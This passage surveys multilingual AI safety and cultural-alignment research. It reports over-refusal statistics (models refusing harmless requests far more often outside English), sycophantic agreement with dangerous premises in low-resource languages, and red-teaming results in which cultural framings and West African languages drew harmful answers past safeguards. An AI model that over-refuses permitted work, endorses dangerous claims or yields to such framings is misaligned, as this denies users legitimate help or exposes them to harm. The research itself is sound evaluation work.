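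Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) show in *ROK-FORTRESS* that language and setting can have separate effects. They used 1,235 tasks about national security and public safety, and wrote 670 of them in four versions, combining English or Korean with an American or a Korean setting. In the Korean setting, for example, a Korean military test site replaced an American one. Native speakers translated and adapted the tasks, and each task had its own list of yes-or-no questions about harmful content.

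Korean-language versions of the prompts drew less harmful output across the models Lee and colleagues tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had expected the opposite, that Korean settings would get past safeguards built around American ones. The effect of the Korean setting varied by model. With plain requests instead of elaborate ones, the advantage of Korean became small in closed models and reversed in open ones, so part of it came from the style of the prompts and not from better safety in Korean.

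Results for West African languages look much worse than those for Korean, which is a high-resource language. Faruna tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 with 14 harmful requests per language. The model refused about 90 percent of them in English, 55 percent in Yoruba, 50 percent in Igbo, 40 percent in Hausa and 35 percent in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers.

These figures probably overstate the effect of language. The English requests were blunt, while the others used cultural framings such as folklore or historical fiction, and Faruna notes that such framing made the model more compliant in English too. The program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained an English phrase such as "I cannot" or was under 20 words, so it would have counted a long refusal in Yoruba as compliance. Faruna does document a harmful answer in each of the four languages, so the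 failures do occur, but these examples don't establish how often.

A fairer comparison would use the same request in literal and localized wording. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, wrote such pairs in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, but they examined the models' internal states, not their answers. They averaged a model's internal state over harmful English questions and subtracted the average over safe ones. The difference, *r*<sub>en</sub>, is a direction that separates harmful from safe questions in English. They calculated the same difference, *r*<sub>ℓ</sub>, in each African language and measured how much of the English direction it contained:

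$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{en}}}\times 100\%$$

The share was below 10 percent in every combination of language and model but one of the 12, Swahili in a Llama model, where it was about 27 percent. Switching from literal to localized wording changed the share by at most about 3 percentage points, so in these small models the language mattered more than the wording. A low share doesn't prove that a model would answer harmfully, because the model could represent danger differently in Hausa and still refuse.

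### Agreement with dangerous premises

A user can also state a dangerous claim as fact, such as that driving after a few drinks is fine, and the assistant may agree. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in 38 languages on 33 topics. Four of the topics, including illegal activities and substance use, were critical for safety.

They avoided the problem of garbled answers by not having the models write any. Each prompt came with two fixed replies, one that agreed and one that disagreed or refused. The researchers scored each reply *y* to a prompt *x* by the log probability that the model assigned to it, divided by its length so that longer replies were not at a disadvantage:

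$$\text{score of reply } y = \frac{\log P(y\mid x)}{\text{number of tokens in } y}$$

A case counted as agreement if the agreeing reply had the higher score. The table shows how often this happened across all topics, in percent. The last column covers five languages that are nearly absent from assistant training, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese:

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Nearly absent |
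|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

The gap was about as large on safety-critical topics as on neutral ones. For Qwen2.5, the first and last columns differed by 19.8 points on safety-critical topics and 18.2 points on neutral topics such as technology and entertainment.

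Much of the increase could be chance. A model that doesn't understand a language would pick the agreeing reply about half the time, and most of the rates in the last column are near 50 percent. But several models picked the agreeing reply more than 70 percent of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. Chance alone doesn't explain rates that high, though the wording of the fixed replies may have made one of them more probable regardless of the prompt.

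Sarvam-M, an Indian model, and Google's Gemma 3 had almost no gap between high-resource and low-resource languages. Shah and colleagues attribute this to training and vocabularies designed for Indian languages, which make up part of the low-resource group. Both models did much worse in the nearly absent languages, so any benefit seems limited to the languages their developers prepared for.

### Refusing harmless requests

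A model could lower its unsafe-response rate to zero by refusing everything, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured both kinds of error. The table shows their results for two models, in percent. The over-refusal rates come from the hardest of three test sets, with 100 prompts per language, so differences of a few points could be chance:

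| Language | Gemma 3 27B: unsafe answers | Gemma 3 27B: over-refusal | Llama 3.3 70B: unsafe answers | Llama 3.3 70B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.4 | 22 | 7.9 | 10 |
| Chinese | 7.9 | 37 | 12.7 | 10 |
| Vietnamese | 8.3 | 53 | 16.2 | 19 |
| Arabic | 8.3 | 46 | 15.2 | 14 |
| Korean | 5.7 | 33 | 12.7 | 11 |
| Thai | 3.5 | 41 | 8.9 | 7 |

Gemma gave unsafe responses at similar rates across languages, but it refused harmless requests more than twice as often in Vietnamese as in English. A safety test with only harmful requests would not detect this difference. Llama's performance in Thai was the closest to its performance in English, and Thai is the only other language in the table that it officially supports.

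An answer can also become less useful without being a refusal, for example by leaving out practical details. To capture this, Yoon and colleagues compared each model with a copy from which someone had removed the refusal behavior. GPT-5-mini judged which of the two gave the more helpful answer to harmless but suspicious-looking requests. The "safety cost" is the win rate of the copy without refusals:

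| Model | English | Average of five other languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues found a higher cost than in English in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and language, which does not support their conclusion that non-English users consistently bear a higher cost. Gemma and Qwen2.5 account for ten of the 13, and Qwen3 had a lower cost than in English in all five languages.

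The copy of Gemma with its refusals removed had a win rate below 50 percent in every language, so the judge still found the original, safety-trained model more helpful on average, but its lead was much smaller outside English. Removing them may have damaged the copy in other ways, which would make the original look better than it should.

The difference between languages seems related to safety, because it shrank to 6.2 points for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5 on ordinary requests that would not trigger a refusal. Longer answers explain part of the difference, since comparing only answers of similar length reduced it to 13.3 and 8.0 points.

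Yoon and colleagues also trained two versions of a small Qwen3 model that differed only in 20,000 training examples. One version got ordinary instructions in six languages, and the other got safety examples in English. On harmless but suspicious-looking requests, the version without safety training won 57.9 percent of the comparisons in English, but only 41.6 percent on average in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. English safety data thus reduced usefulness mainly in English. Gemma and Qwen2.5 lost more usefulness in other languages, and the contrast suggests that training a model to refuse in English does not automatically cause that larger loss.

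## American assumptions and opinions in model answers

An answer can be fluent and harmless and still apply to the wrong country. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, without naming a country. One model answered September 17, 1787, the date for the US Constitution. An answer like this has an unstated default, meaning that it assumes one country's president, laws, currency or holidays although the user never named that country.

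Closeness to American opinion is a separate effect that concerns questions with no factual answer. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked an Anthropic model whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1 percent. In surveys, 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose it. The model's answer was closer to American than to Russian opinion, but not very close to either.

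American assumptions and American opinions need separate tests, because an assistant could give every user the right local tax deadline and still favor American views on religion. Models could have learned either from prompts with American settings, like those in InstructGPT's samples, or from ordinary web pages.

### Language is a poor guide to country

A Nigerian who asks in English when the tax year ends gives no hint that the question is about Nigeria. Questions in other languages can also leave the country unclear. Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a model gave 911, which is correct in Mexico, but Spain uses 112. Mor-Lan and colleagues note that French is an official language of 29 countries.

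Translating a question into Turkish doesn't make a model answer with Turkish assumptions either. Durmus and colleagues asked their model in Turkish whether people should be able to call publicly for violent protests. It said they should and described free expression as a basic right, whereas 57 percent of Turkish respondents said the government should be able to prevent such statements. When asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, the model picked the majority's option, so it had evidently learned something about Turkish opinion.

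*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) compared English and Arabic and found that the language of the prompt and the languages in the pretraining data both affected how closely models' answers matched survey answers. But changing the language can make an answer reflect a country other than the user's.

### Whose holidays and whose laws

Early evidence on defaults comes from *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, in which Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT in 11 languages to list ten items in each of several categories, such as public holidays, songs and mountains. The holidays it listed in Chinese included Halloween, Thanksgiving on its American date, and Independence Day on July 4. In its English answers, an average of 7.3 of the ten items belonged to the culture of English-speaking countries. In its answers in other languages, an average of only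 1.4 fitted the culture of the language used.

The requests did not ask for local examples, so an international list would have been a fair answer. But of the ten holidays listed in Chinese, only Lunar New Year is distinctly Chinese. The score also treats all English-speaking countries as one culture, so it can't separate American defaults from British ones.

Mor-Lan and colleagues measured American defaults directly. They wrote 44 questions whose answers differ by country, such as the legal drinking age, and put them to 32 models in 12 languages. The models answered in their own words. Some local answers happen to match the American one (the drinking age is 21 in Indonesia too), so the researchers subtracted the matches they would expect by coincidence:

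$$B_{US} = \text{share of replies containing the US answer} - \text{share expected by coincidence}$$

In languages other than English, 50 percent of replies contained the US answer, compared with an expected 26 percent, so the average bias was 24 percentage points. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

This average overstates the practical harm. In 17.5 percent of replies, the model gave the right local answer and added the American one. A Korean who asks for "my" international phone code and gets the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan has what they need. A reply that lists several countries is also more likely to include the US answer than the single-answer reply on which the 26 percent is based. It is more serious when the model replaces the local answer with the American one, as with the French constitution, which happened in 6.5 percent of replies.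 In another 8.7 percent, the model preferred the American option where several answers were valid, for example by giving a Spaniard 911.

Within a language, the models favored countries with large populations. Spanish answers fit Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States more often than they would if spread evenly across countries, and Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua less often. English answers favored the United States over South Africa, Australia and New Zealand. This is a reasonable guess about an unknown user, because most native speakers of English are American. But a model that always guesses the most likely country will consistently fail the minority of users from other countries.

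Models use American rules by default in only some answers, and more often in English than in Chinese. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek, 60 short prompts such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". With no further instructions, about 24 percent of the answers to English prompts used US rules, while most of the rest compared several countries or stayed general. About half of the answers to Chinese prompts used China's rules and only about 1 percent used American ones, so someone in Toronto who asked in Chinese would often get China's rules instead of Canada's.

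When the researchers told the models to give only one answer, the share of English prompts that got US rules rose to 74.5 percent. A company that instructs its chatbot to be brief and decisive could make the problem much worse, even if its instructions don't mention any country. Wang and Suresh recommend that assistants ask where the user is or state which country's rules they are describing.

Naming the country removes most of the ambiguity but does not prevent every error. When Mor-Lan and colleagues named the country, the more accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were American answers. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) found that models asked to respond in English mostly used American English, and that asking for British English reduced this but did not always eliminate it.

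### GlobalOpinionQA and its score

To measure closeness of opinion, Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions that researchers had already put to people in many countries. Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys supplied 2,203 of them and the World Values Survey 353. For each question, the score compares the probabilities a model gives to the options, *P<sub>m</sub>*, with the shares of a country's respondents who chose them, *P<sub>c</sub>*. It then averages over the *n* questions:

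$$S_{mc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\big[1 - D(P_m, P_c)\big]$$

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each set of shares with the midpoint between them:

$$D(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}}\,,\qquad M_i=\frac{P_i+Q_i}{2}$$

With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 for identical shares and 1 for shares with no overlap.

Take an invented yes-or-no question. The model gives "yes" a probability of 90 percent, and 60 percent of people in country A say yes. The midpoint is 75 percent yes and 25 percent no. The first sum is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) = 0.105, and the second is 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.75) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) = 0.078. Their average is 0.091, and its square root is 0.30, so the score is 0.70. The table adds a country B, where 30 percent say yes, and a second model that is undecided:

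| | Country A (60% yes) | Country B (30% yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Model that gives "yes" 90% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Model that gives "yes" 50% | 0.91 | 0.83 |

The first model is closer to country A, as expected. But the undecided model scores higher with both countries, even though its answer contains no information about either. It also looks closer to A, but only because people in A are more evenly divided. A high score can therefore reflect indecision as well as agreement. This matters in practice because *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries clustered near the middle of nearly every scale it used.

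The model that Durmus and colleagues tested often put nearly all its probability on one option, so indecision was probably not its main problem. Anthropic had again relied mostly on English feedback from North Americans, but it had also trained the model with written principles, some of which encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. The model's answers were most similar to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

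The researchers then put the question "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?" before each item, for six countries. The model's answers moved toward those of the named country, but sometimes went too far and became stereotypes. About 31 percent of both Russians and Americans said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. By default, the model gave that option a probability of 0.8 percent. When the prompt named Russia, the probability rose to 73.9 percent, and the model's explanation was that Russians hold conservative views. With the same prompt, the probability of "morally acceptable", which 42 percent of Russians chose, was only 0.5 percent.

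In the last test, the model translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers checked the translations. Its answers did not become most similar to opinion in the countries where people mainly speak these languages. Its answers in Russian, for example, were still closer to American and Canadian opinion than to Russian opinion.

### ChatGPT and the GPT models

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, used an older survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Its 24 questions, many of them about work, produce scores on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Cao and colleagues asked ChatGPT how an average American, Chinese, German, Japanese or Spanish person would answer. They then calculated the correlation between its six scores for each country and the real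 ones:

| Country | English: "For an average…" | English: "In the … culture setting" | Local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.70 | 0.41 | – |
| China | −0.77 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Germany | −0.66 | −0.14 | 0.20 |
| Japan | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Spain | 0.26 | −0.06 | 0.32 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT matched American culture best and that English prompts flattened the differences between cultures. The table supports this only weakly. Each correlation is based on six numbers, and none of the correlations is statistically significant. Even one as strong as the 0.70 for the United States would arise by chance 12 percent of the time. A small change in the English wording moved the correlation for China from −0.77 to 0.32. Every prompt also named a nationality, so the study tested how well ChatGPT could imitate a country, not which opinions it expressed by default.

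*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) tested models without naming a country. The final 2024 version covers five OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. It used ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, on subjects such as religion, abortion, trust and respect for authority. The answers place each of 107 countries and territories on a two-dimensional map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress tolerance, gender equality and political participation.

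When the prompt named no country, all five models gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (a distance of 0.20), Andorra (0.21) and the Netherlands (0.45), and farthest from Jordan (4.10). The United States was not among the three closest countries for GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-3.5 Turbo. These results show a lean toward rich Western countries in general rather than the United States in particular.

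Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as an average person born and living in a given country. This brought GPT-4o closer to the survey answers for 71 percent of countries and GPT-4 Turbo for 81 percent. GPT-4o's average distance from the survey answers fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance for Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But the instruction made GPT-4o less accurate for Finland, where the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the method on open models and found that naming a culture still had a consistent effect.

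### Tests of newer models

The Western lean also appears in most newer tests. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put the same ten questions to 12 models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten were in its self-expression half. Four of them were Chinese, and two of those were very close to GPT-4o on that axis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the same side but much nearer the center.

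Luther and Brown (2025) got a more mixed result in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, which used the Hofstede survey. Five of eight models were closest to the United States, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and two models from China's DeepSeek. But the study compared only six countries, so a model closest to Sweden could have counted as American. GPT-4 was closest to Iran, although Tao and colleagues had placed it near Australia and New Zealand and far from Muslim-majority countries such as Jordan and Tunisia. The two surveys cover different topics, and closeness to a country on one evidently doesn't imply closeness on the other. When Luther and Brown named France in the prompt, all eight models gave answers closer to American answers than to French ones.

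How the prompt mentions the country also matters. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four models on 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages, covering 13 countries. The table shows how much closer each change brought the model's answers to local survey answers than its plain English answers had been, on a scale from 0 to 1. Negative numbers mean that the answers moved away:

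| Model | Translated only | "I am from X" | Answer as if from X | Predict someone from X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Translation alone barely helped or made the match worse, as it had for the Anthropic model in 2023. Telling the model where the user comes from, which is closest to ordinary use, had only a small effect. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models. GPT-5.4's gain of 0.073 closed about a fifth of the original gap. No model could match a country completely, because each had to pick a single option and people in every country disagree.

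The gains were largest on religion and much smaller on trust in institutions and on democracy. They were also larger for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India than for Britain, Canada or the United States. The models seem to reproduce large, well-known contrasts between countries better than fine differences between similar ones. Jais, a specialized Arabic model, did worse than all four general models at predicting answers from Arab countries, so training a model for a language doesn't guarantee knowledge of its speakers' opinions.

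The most recent models estimate opinion in named countries quite well. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus to estimate the answers of people in 40 countries. The models generally placed a country near its latest surveyed position, though their estimates lagged by several years. They captured only part of the change in values since about 1999 and rarely reproduced a reversal. A Western lean in current models is therefore less likely to come from missing knowledge. The models can often estimate Egyptian opinion fairly well, for example, but don't use that information unless someone asks for it.

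### Objections to survey tests

Few users ask an assistant to pick an option from 1 to 5, and forcing a choice can create a preference that isn't otherwise there. For example, *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) retested an earlier report that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. GPT-4o again showed such a ranking when given four options and no neutral one. When a neutral option was added, it chose that option in every comparison.

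Free-form answers can also show more bias than multiple choice. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model on cultural norms. With no cultural information in the prompt, the gap in favor of Anglophone norms was 22 to 26 points in free-form answers but −1 to 11 points in multiple choice. Forced choice can therefore hide a default as well as exaggerate one, as in Wang and Suresh's jump from 24 to 74.5 percent. Open-ended tests such as Mor-Lan and colleagues' avoid the problem, but they cover facts, not opinions.

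Small changes in wording are a more serious problem. When Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the options, or asked for a number instead of the option's text, a model's answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. Nguyen and Ahmad found that changing the tone of the instructions moved one Mistral model by 2.4 units on the map, more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan, but moved another model by only 0.11.

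Khan and colleagues also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio, and noise exceeded signal in 42 percent of the combinations of model and question. This is less damaging than it sounds because their "signal" is the difference between models, not between countries. If all the models lean the same way, the signal is small even though the lean is real. Averaging over many wordings, as Tao and colleagues did, reduces the noise. Asking for a whole distribution of answers instead of a single one may also reduce it. Daryani and colleagues cite correlations above 0.96 between the distributions that models gave under different wordings. Khan and colleagues don't regard survey tests as fundamentally invalid. The general Western lean has held up across many models and wordings, but a specific claim, such as that GPT-4o has Finnish values, would not be reliable.

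National figures also hide disagreement within a country. An average of 5.5 on a ten-point scale can mean that everyone is near the middle or that half the people answered 1 and the other half 10, and both cases look the same on the map. GlobalOpinionQA compares the share of people who gave each answer, so it captures how much people disagree on each question, but not who disagrees with whom. A model could match Nigeria's overall shares while representing Muslims in Kano and Christians in Enugu equally badly.

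Agreement with the local majority may be the wrong goal. Wang, Jiao and colleagues asked ChatGPT in Arabic whether it agreed that homosexuality is never justifiable. It strongly disagreed, while the survey answers for Arabic speakers favored agreement. This counts as a failure on a distance score, but a gay user in Amman might disagree. Durmus and colleagues make no claim about how closely a model should match each country, and Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a closer match is better.

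The right goal probably depends on the task. If someone uses an assistant to predict a survey result, the goal is accuracy. If it drafts emails in a user's name, it can misrepresent them by expressing views they don't hold, a risk that Tao and colleagues raise. For personal advice, neither the local majority view nor the American one has obvious authority, and an assistant could set out several views instead. Whatever the task, the assistant should still get facts right for the user's location. A person in Madrid who needs an ambulance, for example, needs the number 112.

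## How much alignment training adds to what pretraining left

Pretraining text is also mostly English, so if an assistant writes poor Bengali or leans toward American opinions, those traits may come from pretraining. For *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) had an AI model tag a sample of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for pretraining. Among English pages with cultural content and an identifiable location, the United States was the most common setting at 18 percent, compared with 8 percent for India and 4 percent for the United Kingdom. A model could learn American defaults from such pages without any preference prompts.

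Researchers can separate the stages by testing the same model before and after each one. Let *G* be a gap, such as a model's score on American English minus its score on Nigerian English. Then

$$G_{\text{final}} = G_{\text{base}} + (G_{\text{SFT}} - G_{\text{base}}) + (G_{\text{final}} - G_{\text{SFT}})$$

The first term is the gap after pretraining, the second is what SFT added, and the third is what preference tuning added. The terms show the stage at which a gap appeared, which isn't always the stage that caused it. A base model may understand American speakers much better than Nigerian ones and still score near zero on both, because it doesn't do the task. SFT then teaches the model to do the task, and the gap that pretraining created appears in the scores.

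### Nine models at three stages

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared nine open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They are two base models and the assistants that developers built from them:

| Base model | After SFT | After preference tuning | Method | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Not released | Llama 2 Chat | PPO | People |
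| Llama 2 | Tülu 2 | Tülu 2 DPO | DPO | GPT-4 |
| Mistral | OpenChat 3.5 | Starling | PPO | GPT-4 |
| Mistral | Mistral SFT | Zephyr | DPO | GPT-4 |

Tülu 2 DPO and Zephyr learned from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of model responses scored by GPT-4. Only Llama 2 Chat learned from human comparisons, and Meta did not release its SFT version. The study therefore can't show what human comparisons alone added to any of these models.

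### American, Indian and Nigerian English

To study dialects, Ryan and colleagues used transcripts of a guessing game played by English-speaking Americans, Indians and Nigerians. One player describes a secret word without using certain forbidden words, and the other tries to guess it. The model reads the conversation up to just before the correct guess and has to name the word.

The Llama 2 base model was right about 5 percent of the time and the Mistral base model about 8 percent, with little difference between dialects. SFT improved the results for all three groups, but most of all for Americans. From Mistral to Mistral SFT, accuracy rose by 29.3 percentage points on American English, 20.3 on Nigerian English and 15.2 on Indian English. An earlier version of the paper by Ryan and colleagues gives the resulting gaps, in percentage points:

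| Model | American minus Indian | American minus Nigerian |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Mistral SFT | 15.0 | 10.3 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 16.9 | 9.7 |

The largest gap in the study was 17.1 points, and preference tuning changed scores by much less. It significantly improved Zephyr's score on American English, while Starling's scores did not differ significantly from OpenChat's.

The gaps grew partly because the scores rose. The base model got only 8 percent of its guesses right, so it could not have had a gap of 15 points. SFT raised the American score to roughly 37 percent, about 4.7 times the base score. If the other scores had risen in the same proportion, the gap between American and Indian English would have grown from 1 point to less than 5. The actual gap of 15 points suggests that SFT favored American English. But the few games the base model got right may have been too easy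 to reveal a difference that was already there.

The pattern did not hold for every model. Ryan and colleagues also tested Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, whose chat version had SFT but no preference tuning. It gained 7.4 points on Indian English, 4.0 on American English and 2.4 on Nigerian English. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 at first seemed to get worse with alignment training, because the chat version explained its guesses and exceeded the ten-token limit. With a higher limit, it improved and did best on American English.

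### Gains in other languages

Ryan and colleagues gave the models two tests in nine languages, including Arabic, Bengali, Korean and Swahili. In Belebele, the model reads a passage and picks one of four answers. In TyDiQA, it must copy the answer from a passage. Alignment training raised the Belebele scores in most languages and never lowered one significantly. On TyDiQA, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, while Zephyr became significantly worse in six of the nine.

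The languages of the SFT data offer an explanation. Two language-detection programs checked each utterance, meaning a single message from the user or the assistant, and Ryan and colleagues discarded those on which the programs disagreed. The table shows some of the counts for the data behind Tülu 2 and for UltraChat, the dataset behind Mistral SFT. The shares are recalculated from the counts, because some of the published percentages are really fractions:

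| Language | Share of Tülu | Share of UltraChat | Tülu utterances | UltraChat utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.9% | 99.9% | 1,146,844 | 1,458,969 |
| Spanish | 2.5% | 0.06% | 33,091 | 876 |
| French | 2.3% | 0.02% | 30,977 | 359 |
| Korean | 1.8% | 0.0003% | 23,293 | 4 |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 0.0002% | 3,761 | 3 |
| Bengali | 0.005% | 0% | 71 | 0 |

Tülu's developers meant to train an English assistant, but 13.1 percent of their data was in other languages. More than 80 percent of the non-English data came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share.

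Ryan and colleagues credit this data for Tülu's gains. The fairest comparison is between Starling and Zephyr, because both started from Mistral. OpenChat, the SFT model behind Starling, also used ShareGPT, whereas Zephyr's SFT data was almost entirely English. Bengali results on TyDiQA fell for all the assistants, by only 0.8 percent for Starling but by 9.7 percent for Zephyr, 8.2 percent for Tülu and 12.7 percent for Llama 2 Chat. But the two datasets also differ in topics and style, and OpenChat's full data is not public.

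The explanation doesn't fit every result. Tülu's reading comprehension improved in all nine languages, including Bengali, though 71 Bengali utterances out of 1.3 million can't have taught it much of the language. The gain more likely came from learning to answer multiple-choice questions, which can carry over from English. Copying an answer out of a Bengali passage requires the model to produce Bengali text, which may be why it got worse at that task.

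### Opinions before and after

To measure opinions, Ryan and colleagues chose 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that surveys had asked in all of seven countries. They calculated how much more closely each model's answers matched American opinion than opinion in each of the other countries. These are the results for Llama 2, in percentage points, where a positive number means that the model was closer to the United States:

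| Compared with | Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 |

The other models were also closer to Nigerian than to American opinion before alignment training and closer to American opinion afterward. Their closeness to American opinion did not change significantly relative to German and Australian opinion, so the shift was toward a group of mostly Western countries rather than the United States alone.

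Such a shift can occur without American prompts. Yi, which a Chinese company trained on a dataset almost entirely in Chinese, also moved away from Jordanian, Chinese and Nigerian opinion relative to American opinion. Part of the change may also come from how similarity is scored. A model whose answers are evenly split scores closest to whichever country is most evenly divided, so a model whose answers become less evenly split can appear to shift toward a different country.

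Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that the training data explains the Western lean. In their test, AceGPT, a model adapted to Arabic, did not move toward Arab values and could not be placed on the map. They blame the survey more than the data, because the survey has ten questions in English. The objection is reasonable for tests of finished models but weaker against Ryan and colleagues, who used the same questions before and after training.

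### Starling and its reward model

Starling's reward model ranked countries much as Americans do, but the assistant trained on it did not. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit, such as "Which country has the best flag?" For each question, they prepared a one-sentence answer with a blank for the country and filled it with each of 181 names. The reward model scored every version. The researchers then averaged each country's rank across the questions, reversing the rank for questions about something bad.

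The reward model ranked the United States second, behind Morocco. Its ranking of 21 countries had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' views of them in Gallup's 2017 poll and 0.85 in its 2023 poll.

These correlations are weak evidence about the other 160 countries. Botswana, Senegal and Tunisia are in the top ten of the full list, and Germany is 117th, below Kenya and Jordan. The preferences for the top countries were also mild. Random ranking would give each country an average rank of 91, and the United Kingdom, the highest-ranked of the countries in both polls, averaged 68. North Korea averaged 152.

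Ryan and colleagues then ranked the countries by the probability the language models assigned to the same sentences. Starling's ranking closely resembled those of Mistral and the other models built on it, but not that of its own reward model. The researchers conclude that the prompts used in preference tuning did not include such questions, so Starling kept its base model's preferences.

The mathematics of RLHF supports this reading. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion. In the notation used for InstructGPT, it is

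$$\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *Z<sub>x</sub>* makes the probabilities add up to 1. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, an answer that scores just 0.1 higher than another would have its odds multiplied by *e*<sup>5</sup>, or about 148. Real training stops far short of this. But it pushes directly only on the prompts *x* that the policy answers, and other prompts change only through the parameters they share.

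A slanted reward model needs suitable prompts to pass its slant on to the policy. In InstructGPT's case, a customer's request for a wedding story could have let the labelers' tastes influence the policy. If nobody sent a question about Nigerian exam registration, training would have left the base model's answer to it mostly unchanged. The narrow range of prompts may therefore have limited how far the labelers' preferences spread, while leaving users elsewhere with whatever pretraining had produced.

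### Other explanations for Starling

Ryan and colleagues don't report searching Starling's training prompts for questions about countries, so the absence of such questions is an inference. They need not be rare in preference data. Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in 17.9 percent of the prompts in UltraFeedback, compared with 12.1 percent in Dolci, a large SFT dataset. Yet they describe cultural content as declining from SFT to preference data. It does decline within most subject areas, but 42 percent of the Dolci sample was mathematics, which lowers Dolci's overall percentage. However, few of the cultural prompts are likely to ask which country is best.

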